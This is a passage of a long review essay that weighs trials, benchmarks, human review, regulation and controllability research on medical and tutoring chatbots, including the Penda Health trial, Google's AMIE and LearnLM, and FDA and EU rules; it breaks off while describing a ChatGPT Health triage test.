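Supporters of measured reliability regard a randomised trial as much better evidence than a test score because it can measure what happens to patients. Agweyu and colleagues published one of the largest such trials so far in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It took place in 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there.

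The team randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. As an officer filled in a patient's record, the tool sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed the officer a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Green meant no problem and red meant a critical concern. Officers could follow the advice or ignore it, and patients never saw it.

Between April and July 2025, the team enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned them 3 and 14 days later without knowing which kind of officer had treated them. Treatment failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians independently judged each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

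Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the model (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the model, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. Suppose there are only two clinics, and clinic A treats sicker patients:

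| | Failures without the model | Failures with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The model does better in each clinic but worse overall because three-quarters of its patients went to the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. The adjusted analysis accounts for such differences by giving each clinic and each officer a separate baseline.

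The real trial had this kind of imbalance because it randomised officers, not patients, and the officers worked at different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients treated with the model and 401 treated without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the two results differ, but this imbalance is the most likely reason. In 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimate favoured the model.

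The adjusted result is the better guide, but it's weak evidence of a benefit. The interval includes no effect, and the direction of the estimated effect depends on the statistical model. The team also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the model and 29 in the other. With only about 100 failures in each group, a few failures among the missing patients could shift the estimate noticeably.

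The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Other results were clearer. Reviewers who read 2,000 patient records found that officers with the model had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. Antibiotic costs were 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Correct antibiotic use did not measurably change.

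An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with a red alert. It judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice clinically unjustified. The trial therefore measured the effect of making good advice available to officers who often didn't fully follow it. More consistent use might produce a larger benefit, but it might also produce more harm from the 4.2% of outputs judged unsafe or inappropriate.

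### What "no worse than existing care" requires

The trial's abstract concludes that the model's assistance "was safe", but the discussion adds that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the model. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients.

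Medical researchers use a standard method, the non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is no worse than existing care. They decide in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, and the treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. For example, a health service might accept up to two extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients in return for shorter queues. The Kenyan interval, which ends at one extra failure, would have passed with that margin. But Agweyu and colleagues didn't set a margin beforehand, and anyone setting one now could pick a margin that the result already meets.

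Companies also replace their models faster than researchers finish trials of them. This trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and by the time its results appeared, free users of ChatGPT had GPT-5.5 Instant. Agweyu and colleagues think newer versions will probably do better and describe their findings as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". They may well be right about average performance, but a hospital would still be using a trial of one model to justify buying another, which regulators would not usually allow for a medicine.

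### A trial of a chatbot for patients in China

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is closer to the parent's situation, because patients used the chatbot directly, whereas the Kenyan patients never spoke to the model. The chatbot, P&P Care, runs on GPT-4o mini. It asks about symptoms and medical history, then suggests possible diagnoses and tests. Patients, carers and health workers helped design it for people with little experience of such software.

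In March 2025 the team recruited adults in 11 Chinese provinces, more than half of them in rural areas, and analysed 2,113 consultations. All the participants used the chatbot, and the team randomised only whether they first got access to lessons on how to use it. The lessons used videos of no more than 30 seconds and covered topics such as how to start and end a conversation.

Raters who didn't know which group each conversation came from scored how well it showed that the patient understood their own health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. The lessons also raised the ratings for the chatbot's side of the conversation, for example from 3.70 to 4.12 for completeness. Patients' own ratings of how well they understood their needs hardly differed between the groups (3.79 and 3.72).

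This is good evidence that short lessons help people get more out of a chatbot. No group received ordinary care, so it isn't randomised evidence that the chatbot is as good as a doctor. The team had wanted such a group, but there were too few physicians, and many were reluctant to record their work.

It instead collected 110 conversations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine website, and had physicians rate them. For diagnosis, the chatbot with lessons averaged 4.13 out of 5, the clinics 2.86 and the telemedicine doctors 2.30. Those gaps are large, but different patients had chosen each kind of care, and the clinic conversations were easy to recognise from their small talk. Clinicians also examined the patient in 39.1% of the clinic visits. A doctor who listens to a child's chest may learn more than the transcript shows, and raters who read only the transcript can't give credit for that.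 Li and colleagues write that "future RCTs directly comparing P&P Care with real-time usual care are needed".

They also report that all the chatbot's responses were safe and free of hallucinations, according to automated and human checks. This seems implausible for nearly 2.9 million words of conversation. One automated check looks for contradictions between a model's own answers, so it can miss a mistake that the model makes every time. Even if the checks were perfect, finding no errors in 2,113 consultations would be compatible with an error in about one consultation in 700.

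### Averages and rare severe errors

Critics object that an average, whether measured or proven, can hide the most serious errors. A chatbot could give better advice than a nurse on nearly every question about fever and still tell one parent in 10,000 to wait until morning with a child who has meningitis. Neither trial could have detected an error that rare.

Supporters answer that testers can measure severe errors separately. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, did this with 2,069 clinical questions, each weighted from 1 to 5 by how serious a mistake would be. The six models tested averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.96 on not discouraging essential vaccinations, but only 0.51 on calculating doses and 0.48 on allowing for severe allergies.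 (The top-scoring model, MedGPT, comes from the company that employs several of the lead researchers, so its lead needs independent confirmation.)

This answers part of the objection. A hospital could set one limit for all errors and a much stricter one for missed emergencies, and refuse any chatbot that failed either. But developers don't yet report the results it would need to do this. The health section of the Astra system card gives average scores but no worst-at-$k$ figure, and a reader can't tell from a score of 64.7 whether the model lost points for its tone or for recommending a fatal dose.

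Supporters also point out that existing care has rare, severe errors, and that clinics are allowed to operate without proving they will never miss a case of meningitis. This is a good argument against demanding such proof only from chatbots, but a chatbot's severe errors could still be more common than a clinic's. A chatbot can also repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks a similar question, while different nurses tend to make different mistakes.

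Medicine relies on monitoring drugs after they go on sale to catch problems too rare to find in a trial. OpenAI similarly uses software to look for possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health answers, and reports that the share of answers with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. That could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, either would leave millions of flagged answers. The software also checks only the conversation. If a parent follows bad advice and has to take her daughter to hospital the next morning, OpenAI will not know unless somebody connects the two and reports it.

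## The case for assuring the supervised system, not the model

A hospital that runs its own chatbot has a better chance of learning what happened to that girl. Its staff can link Tuesday night's chat to Wednesday's admission, and they can switch the chatbot off while they investigate. Advocates of supervised systems think assurance should come from arrangements like this. They expect the model to make mistakes, and they design the rest of the system so that few reach a patient or a pupil.

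In such a system, the hospital might offer the parent the chatbot only for fever in children over one year old. Before the model writes anything, ordinary software would ask about a fixed list of danger signs and show the emergency number if the parent answers "yes" to any of them. A nurse would read the model's draft advice and approve it, correct it or phone the parent. Clinicians would reread a sample of old chats every month, and a named doctor would have the authority to withdraw the chatbot.

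On this view, a hospital should care less about how often the model is wrong than about how often a wrong answer gets past all these checks. Human supervision also keeps a person accountable for the advice, which is already the legal norm for diagnosis and treatment in most countries.

### Treating the chatbot as a medical device

Stephen Gilbert of TU Dresden and four colleagues made an early case for this in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. They argued that a language model becomes a medical device once people use it for medical decisions, and that regulators must treat it as one, according to the abstract on the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) discussion page *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). TU Dresden (2023) quotes Gilbert as saying that chatbots then lacked bias control, explainability, systems of oversight, validation and transparency. He wanted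 developers to show a regulator that their chatbots were safe and clinically beneficial before selling them.

Device status matters because a regulator approves a device for a stated purpose, and its manufacturer must answer for it and monitor it after sale. A general-purpose model has no stated medical purpose to test it against. *A future role for health applications of large language models*, a later paper from Gilbert's group by Freyer, Wiest and colleagues, explains that approval is difficult even for products with a stated medical purpose, because their outputs vary a lot, nobody can explain them well, and some are hallucinations.

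Narrowing a chatbot's purpose can reduce these problems. *Chatbots in medicine* recommends using retrieval to restrict the chatbot to a verified knowledge base and continuing to supervise it, because the model can still misread what it retrieves.

The approach also leaves a large gap. Under the UK regulator's position, set out in MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), whether a model counts as a device depends on what its developer intends and claims. A model adapted for medical use is likely to count, while a general-purpose model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to. The parent could therefore ask two chatbots the same question about paracetamol and have legal protection with only one. Gilbert's group would close part of this gap by judging a chatbot on what it does. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*,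 argue that any language model providing therapy-like functions should count as a device.

### A chatbot that waits for a doctor's approval

Google has tested guardrailed AMIE, a version of its experimental diagnostic chatbot that asks the questions and leaves a physician to decide on the advice (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

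AMIE first collects the patient's symptoms and medical history in a text chat. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to help distinguish between them. At the end, it summarises the information it has gathered, lets the patient correct the summary and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

During the chat, AMIE must not offer a diagnosis or recommend any treatment, test or other step tailored to the patient. Instructions alone might not prevent this, because worried patients ask for answers and the model is trained to be helpful. A second program, the guardrail agent, therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it makes up to three attempts to revise the reply.

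After the chat, a third program writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with the probable diagnosis and next steps. It uses constrained decoding to keep the note in its standard format. The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen and can edit the note and the message. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. If the parent used this system, AMIE could ask whether her daughter's rash fades under pressure, but it couldn't suggest a dose until a physician had approved it.

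Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors, who played each of 60 patients three times, consulting AMIE once, an early-career primary care physician once, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant once. All three had to withhold individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the chat, and an independent group of physicians rated the results.

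| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed danger signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct (graded by software) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |

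AMIE did well here, but the clinicians were doing an unfamiliar task without training. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go, so the rule against giving advice may have hindered them. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The guardrail reduced individual advice but did not rule it out. A rater saw possible advice in 6 of AMIE's 60 consultations and definite advice in none, which is compatible with a true rate of definite advice of up to 5%. The definition of advice is also uncertain, since three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE dialogues as advice or not agreed on 80% of them.

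### A tutor who approves every message

Human approval has had a larger test in schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in their normal lessons. LearnLM is a Google model fine-tuned for teaching.

Some pupils received only a prewritten hint after a wrong answer. For the others, the platform opened a chat and randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM. In the supervised chats, the model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it, and instructions to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer. The tutor read each draft reply and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

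The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They changed only one or two characters in about another 2%, usually to remove an emoji. Most of their larger changes had little to do with mathematical mistakes. About 44% of all edits adjusted the pace, often because a pupil had found the answer and LearnLM kept generating questions about why it was right. Another 34% made the facts or context clearer, and 20% changed the tone.

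Pupils learned at least about as much from the supervised model as from a tutor alone. They got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a supervised chat, 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone, and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference between the two kinds of chat was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 better. This is good evidence for combining the model with a tutor, but no pupils used LearnLM without a tutor, so we can't tell from the trial how much the supervision contributed.

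The trial's error rate looks very low. A review of LearnLM's drafts found no harmful content and five factual errors, reported as 0.1% of all drafts. One draft included the question "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?", and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another gave a pupil's choice as "certain", which the tutor changed to "impossible".

The review for errors, however, covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it couldn't find errors they had overlooked in the 2,691 they approved. Tutors had dealt with the five known errors at the time, and the trial doesn't show how many others they missed. Eedi could find out fairly cheaply by asking other tutors to reread a random sample of approved drafts. If they reread 300 and found no errors, the true error rate among approved drafts would probably be below 1%.

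### Whether reviewers make the answers better

Approval helps only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the model gets a share $e$ of answers wrong, reviewers correct a share $d$ of those, and they spoil a share $h$ of the answers that were right. The share of wrong answers that reaches patients is

$$r=e(1-d)+(1-e)h$$

With $e=2\%$, $d=90\%$ and $h=0.5\%$, a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 answers. Reviewers miss 20 of them and spoil 49 good answers, leaving 69 wrong answers instead of 200. If a better model makes only 50 errors, the same reviewers miss 5 and spoil about 50 good answers, leaving 55 wrong, which is slightly worse than no review at all. As models improve, reviewers have to spoil fewer good answers for review to remain useful.

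In the AMIE study, the overseeing physicians' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Independent raters judged that the physicians had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Edits generally improved the diagnoses of the human clinicians, whose notes had more room for improvement.

Physicians did better at correcting invented details. In one of AMIE's notes, the model left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues say physicians consistently corrected errors like this, but they base the claim on reading the edits and give no detection rate.

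The edit results are not conclusive evidence about human approval. The physicians had no training in the task and few options apart from editing the note or asking for a follow-up. Some of their edits added safety advice or shortened a long note, which may not have improved the ratings. AMIE's diagnoses were also already good, so changes had more room to make them worse than better. Still, a hospital can't assume that a doctor's approval makes an answer safer, so it has to measure $d$ and $h$ for its own reviewers.

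The most direct way to measure $d$ is to plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewers approve. Neither Google study did this. For example, a hospital could slip in a dose calculated for 21 kg instead of 12 kg and intercept the message before it reached a parent. Reviewers might catch fewer errors over time if they see hundreds of good drafts and start to skim. They can also reject good output, as in the Kenyan trial, where clinical officers often disregarded valid alerts without good reason.

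Reviewers will find it especially hard to catch something the chatbot never asked about. AMIE covered about two-thirds of the danger signs on the examiners' lists. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every one. But if the system doesn't ask about a rash and the parent doesn't mention it, the physician will read a note that looks complete and describes an ordinary fever. She can request a follow-up only if she notices the gap.

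### What approval costs in time

Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 10 minutes and a review takes 6, a doctor in an overstretched clinic could handle ten patients an hour instead of six. The two times come from separate studies, though, and physicians told interviewers that reviewing took significant effort. AMIE's notes were also much longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review.

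There is less evidence on how the model affects tutors' time. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of tutors chose support for helping several pupils at once. In an informal simulation after the trial, they handled more simultaneous chats with the model than without it. The trial couldn't measure this because tutors switched between supervised and ordinary chats within the same lesson.

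Savings of this size are far too small for humans to approve every answer from a general chatbot. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users asked just one question that week, and a doctor needed only a minute to check each answer, checking would occupy about 96,000 doctors working 40 hours a week. Human approval is realistic for smaller groups, such as a hospital's patients or a school's pupils.

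Some services save time by being selective. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives. This works only if the chatbot can identify those questions. They also describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, which excludes high-risk conversations. A doctor has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation.

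AMIE's physicians review cases after the chat has ended, at a time that suits them, but a child with meningitis may not be able to wait. Several physicians in the study wanted more flexible ways to escalate cases and to contact patients directly. Because review can come too late, the fixed questions about danger signs have to come first, and the emergency message has to appear without anyone's approval. The system then depends on a rule applied without a clinician for its most urgent cases.

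### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to consider how it would regulate such systems. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper, which is open for comment until 19 October. The paper sets no requirements, and FDA describes it on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page as neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

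FDA proposes to judge risk by how much the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity. At the first, the software is non-directive, which would probably include explaining what a fever is. At the second, it directs an action, such as telling the parent to give one spoonful. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) adds that software for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able to recognise an error.

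The proposed assessment imitates the way doctors qualify and practise. It would begin with benchmark tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, roughly like a student's examinations. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It could use actors, as in the AMIE study, or "shadow deployment", in which the software usually processes real cases without affecting care. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of answers and watch for falling performance.

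FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Some version of the trade seems hard to avoid for errors too rare to show up in a trial. The first patients would bear more of the risk, so the monitoring would have to detect harm quickly, and someone would need the power to stop the product.

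According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished product, not just rely on tests of the model inside it. This fits the case for assuring whole systems. FDA also wants to know how a manufacturer could detect and respond when another company updates that model, the kind of change that led to Tessa's failure. But the discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require or which chatbots count as devices. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

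Some software that advises professionals falls outside US device regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, among other conditions, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software also addresses these conditions. A chatbot that advises a parent directly can't use this exemption, because a parent isn't a professional. Gilbert argues in Healthcare in Europe that the models can't qualify in any case, because they lack explainability. A developer might answer that a doctor can check a recommendation against a formulary without knowing how the model produced it.

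The European Union already has binding legislation, though its main duties for these systems have not yet taken effect. Article 15 of its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also requires providers to help those people stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system.

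High-risk uses in education include deciding admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned and detecting cheating in tests. An AI tutor that assesses a pupil and uses the result to steer her learning would probably count as high-risk, while one that only explains a worked solution might not. In health care, the high-risk category covers emergency triage and AI medical devices that an independent body must certify. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

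None of these rules requires a guarantee that every answer will be correct. US device law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and Covington sees no sign that FDA wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. Under the EU's "appropriate" standard, the acceptable error rate depends on the product's purpose. Under either system, a manufacturer could sell a chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong dose, provided it had shown that the remaining risk was acceptable for the stated use.

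## Whether control works from every starting point

To show that a chatbot's remaining risk is acceptable, a manufacturer has to know whether the chatbot's controls work across all the conversations people have with it. For example, a hospital might instruct its chatbot to send any child with danger signs to the emergency department. The instruction might work when a parent mentions a rash in the first message, but fail when the parent first asks about paracetamol and mentions the rash three messages later. An average over many test conversations could hide this failure.

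### Dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl*, a 2026 paper from Apple by Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, proposes a way to measure this. The method comes from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to work out, for example, which positions a robot arm can reach.

They describe a conversation with three quantities. The *state* $x_t$ is the opening text at the start and the model's latest reply after that. The *control input* $u_t$ is anything the user or developer can change to influence the next reply, such as a prompt or a steering vector. The *readout* $y_t$ is the measurement of the reply. In symbols,

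$$x_t=\phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\,u_{t-1},\dots,u_0),\qquad y_t=h(x_t)$$

where $\phi$ is the model and $h$ is the function that scores a reply. In the hospital's case, $x_0$ could be the parent's first message, $u_0$ the hospital's instruction, and $y_1$ the urgency of the advice she gets.

The *reachable set* of an opening contains every readout value that some choice of inputs can produce from that opening. The *controllable set* contains the values reachable from all openings. Cheng and colleagues define a looser version, the $\alpha$-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of openings. For $\alpha=0.1$, that fraction is 90%, so if the hospital's prompts can produce "go to the emergency department" from only 80% of openings, that advice is outside the set.

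A model that can produce every value may still not produce the one the user asks for. Cheng and colleagues call the match between request and output *calibration*, and they measure it separately. They asked image generators for pictures with a given percentage of colour saturation. Two generators covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user who wanted a particular level would have to keep generating images until one happened to have it.

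### How many conversations to test

Nobody can list everything a model might write, so the method relies on sampling. The developer divides the readout into $N$ bins, draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution, and runs the model $m$ times from one opening. Bins with a probability below some minimum $p$ count as negligible. The first theorem is that if

$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

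then, with probability at least $1-\delta_R$, the runs hit every bin whose probability is $p$ or more. The proof is short. All $m$ runs miss such a bin with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and the formula makes this no larger than $\delta_R$.

The developer then repeats the procedure from $k$ randomly chosen openings and keeps only the bins that the model hit from every one. The second theorem requires

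$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance for bins wrongly kept in the estimate, with each bin weighted by the share of openings that can reach it. The error stays within this tolerance with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the model works.

Suppose the readout has 10 bins, the minimum probability is 0.05, and the developer accepts a failure chance of 0.001 for each opening. The first formula gives $\ln(0.0001)/\ln(0.95)=179.6$, so the developer must run each opening 180 times. For 90% controllability, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ both at 0.05, the second formula gives $\ln(0.0025)/\ln(0.9)=56.9$, so the developer must test 57 openings. The whole test takes $57\times180=10{,}260$ runs, and the joint confidence is $0.95\times0.999^{57}$, or about 0.90.

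Fifty-seven openings are enough because, if fewer than 90% of openings can produce a given value, the chance that 57 random openings all produce it is below $0.9^{57}$, or about 0.25%. With ten bins, the chance that this happens for at least one such value is at most 2.5%.

The test can also reject values that most openings can reach. A value that 95% of openings can reach will pass all 57 draws only about 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues say that their estimate never leaves out a value that belongs in the $\alpha$-controllable set, but this is true only of values that every opening can reach. A pass is therefore good evidence that control is possible from most openings, but just a few bad openings may cause a failure.

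### Reaching a safe answer and avoiding an unsafe one

Suppose a chatbot tells parents who describe signs of meningitis to go to the emergency department in 90% of runs and to see a doctor next week in the other 10%. If this happens however the conversation opens, both kinds of advice are in the controllable set. A hospital using the chatbot could truthfully report that the safe answer was controllable, even though one parent in ten would get the dangerous one.

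The paper's own example of a safety test has this weakness. A developer wants to know whether prompting can keep a toxicity score between 0 and 0.4. The test checks whether the model can reach every part of that range. A model whose scores covered everything from 0 to 0.8 would pass, although many of its replies would be too toxic. A model that always scored below 0.07 would fail because it never reached 0.3. (The example also calls for 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073.)

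The developer can instead count unsafe replies and use the sampling theorem to limit how probable they are. If 180 runs from one opening include no unsafe replies, the probability of an unsafe reply from that opening is very likely below 5%. But an unsafe reply that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only about a one in six chance of appearing in those 180. This kind of test measures reliability, and it takes many more runs to show that unsafe replies stay below a strict limit.

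Controllability is still worth testing first. If, for some conversation openings, no prompt the hospital is willing to use can produce the emergency advice, the hospital needs a different control method, such as the fixed questions about danger signs.

### How controllable small models were

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to tasks much simpler than medical advice. In the main one, a user asks for a story with a given percentage of formality, and a separate network scores the result. If the score doesn't match the request, the user replies that the story was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and scored percentages. The openings were ordinary conversation starters unrelated to formality.

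Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models tested, which have 3 to 4 billion weights, was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

The feedback sometimes helped. When Qwen3-4B was asked for text that was 25.65% formal, its first attempt scored 12.27% and its second 25.24%. At other times the model got stuck. When asked for 96.31%, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. The user told it each time that the text was too formal, but it replaced "at once" with "immediately" and "without delay", and finally went back to "at once".

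Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B could match the requested level of formality but wasn't fully controllable when asked for an even or odd number. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B reached 61% of the range from the tested openings, while Qwen3-4B reached only 7%. Qwen3-4B often used stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

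SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy on even and odd numbers, but it failed the controllability test because, from at least one opening, it never produced one of the two kinds of number. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this failure.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without examples, and found that larger models could control more of the formality range. But even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the formality at random would give an average error of about 0.33. Always writing text of formality 0.5, whatever the request, would give about 0.25, the same as the largest model.

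These results don't show that the chatbots parents use are uncontrollable, because those chatbots run on much larger models and a request for "25.65% formal" is unusual. Cheng and colleagues also say that their guarantees don't transfer to a different set of inputs, openings or readout. A hospital would have to run its own test with parents' real first messages, and repeat it after changing its prompt or model. The test would also need a readout that distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice.

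### Steering a model's activations

Steering vectors, which change a model's activations directly instead of asking it to behave differently, have had uneven results. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2025 study by Da Silva and colleagues, and concludes that a vector's effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer of the model. The effect can also weaken when the inputs differ from those the developer used to make the vector.

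Much of this research uses a method called contrastive activation addition. The developer collects pairs of examples, such as a cautious and an incautious answer to the same question, and records the model's activations for each. The steering vector is the average difference,

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the wanted and unwanted example in pair $i$. Adding $v$ while the model writes should make its answers more cautious.

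This works well if the differences all point the same way. Suppose the difference points one way in three of four pairs and exactly the opposite way in the fourth. The average points the same way as the majority, so adding it makes answers to questions like the fourth less cautious. Researchers call such inputs anti-steerable.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine similarity to measure how well the individual differences agree with their average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. In the example, the average agreement is $(1+1+1-1)/4=0.5$. When agreement was higher, steering tended to have larger effects and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. The paper attributes most of the unreliability to differences that vary in direction rather than size, so a developer probably can't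 fix it by applying the steering vector more strongly.

*Signatures of Steerability* adds that, across several model families, steering tends to work better when the activations for wanted and unwanted examples are well separated. A developer can therefore check this separation before relying on a steering vector, and drop vectors that look unpromising. But these are correlations over whole sets of examples, so they can't guarantee that steering will push the chatbot's answer to a particular parent in the right direction.

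### False details in case notes

A conversation can also start from something untrue. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put fabricated details into short clinical cases and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on them. For instance, a note might mention a disease that doesn't exist, and the model might recommend a treatment for it.

Averaged over all the models, the rate was 66%. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered it to 44%. The best model, GPT-4o, improved from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. (The abstract also gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", which can't include GPT-4o with the cautionary prompt.)

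The prompt prevented a third of the errors and more than half of GPT-4o's. But a developer who tried it on a few cases could easily mistake it for a solution. If a hospital's notes contained 1,000 such details, GPT-4o with the prompt would still elaborate on about 230 of them.

These percentages apply only to cases with a planted falsehood, which are presumably a small minority in practice. The models are also old. A hospital would have to repeat the test on its own model and estimate how often its real notes contain such errors.

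### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how its advice changed when they altered details of a case (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. For each of these 60 vignettes, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble accessing care, and whether the patient reported someone else's remark, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This made 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians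 had already decided which level was correct, or which two adjacent levels were acceptable in the less clear "edge" cases.

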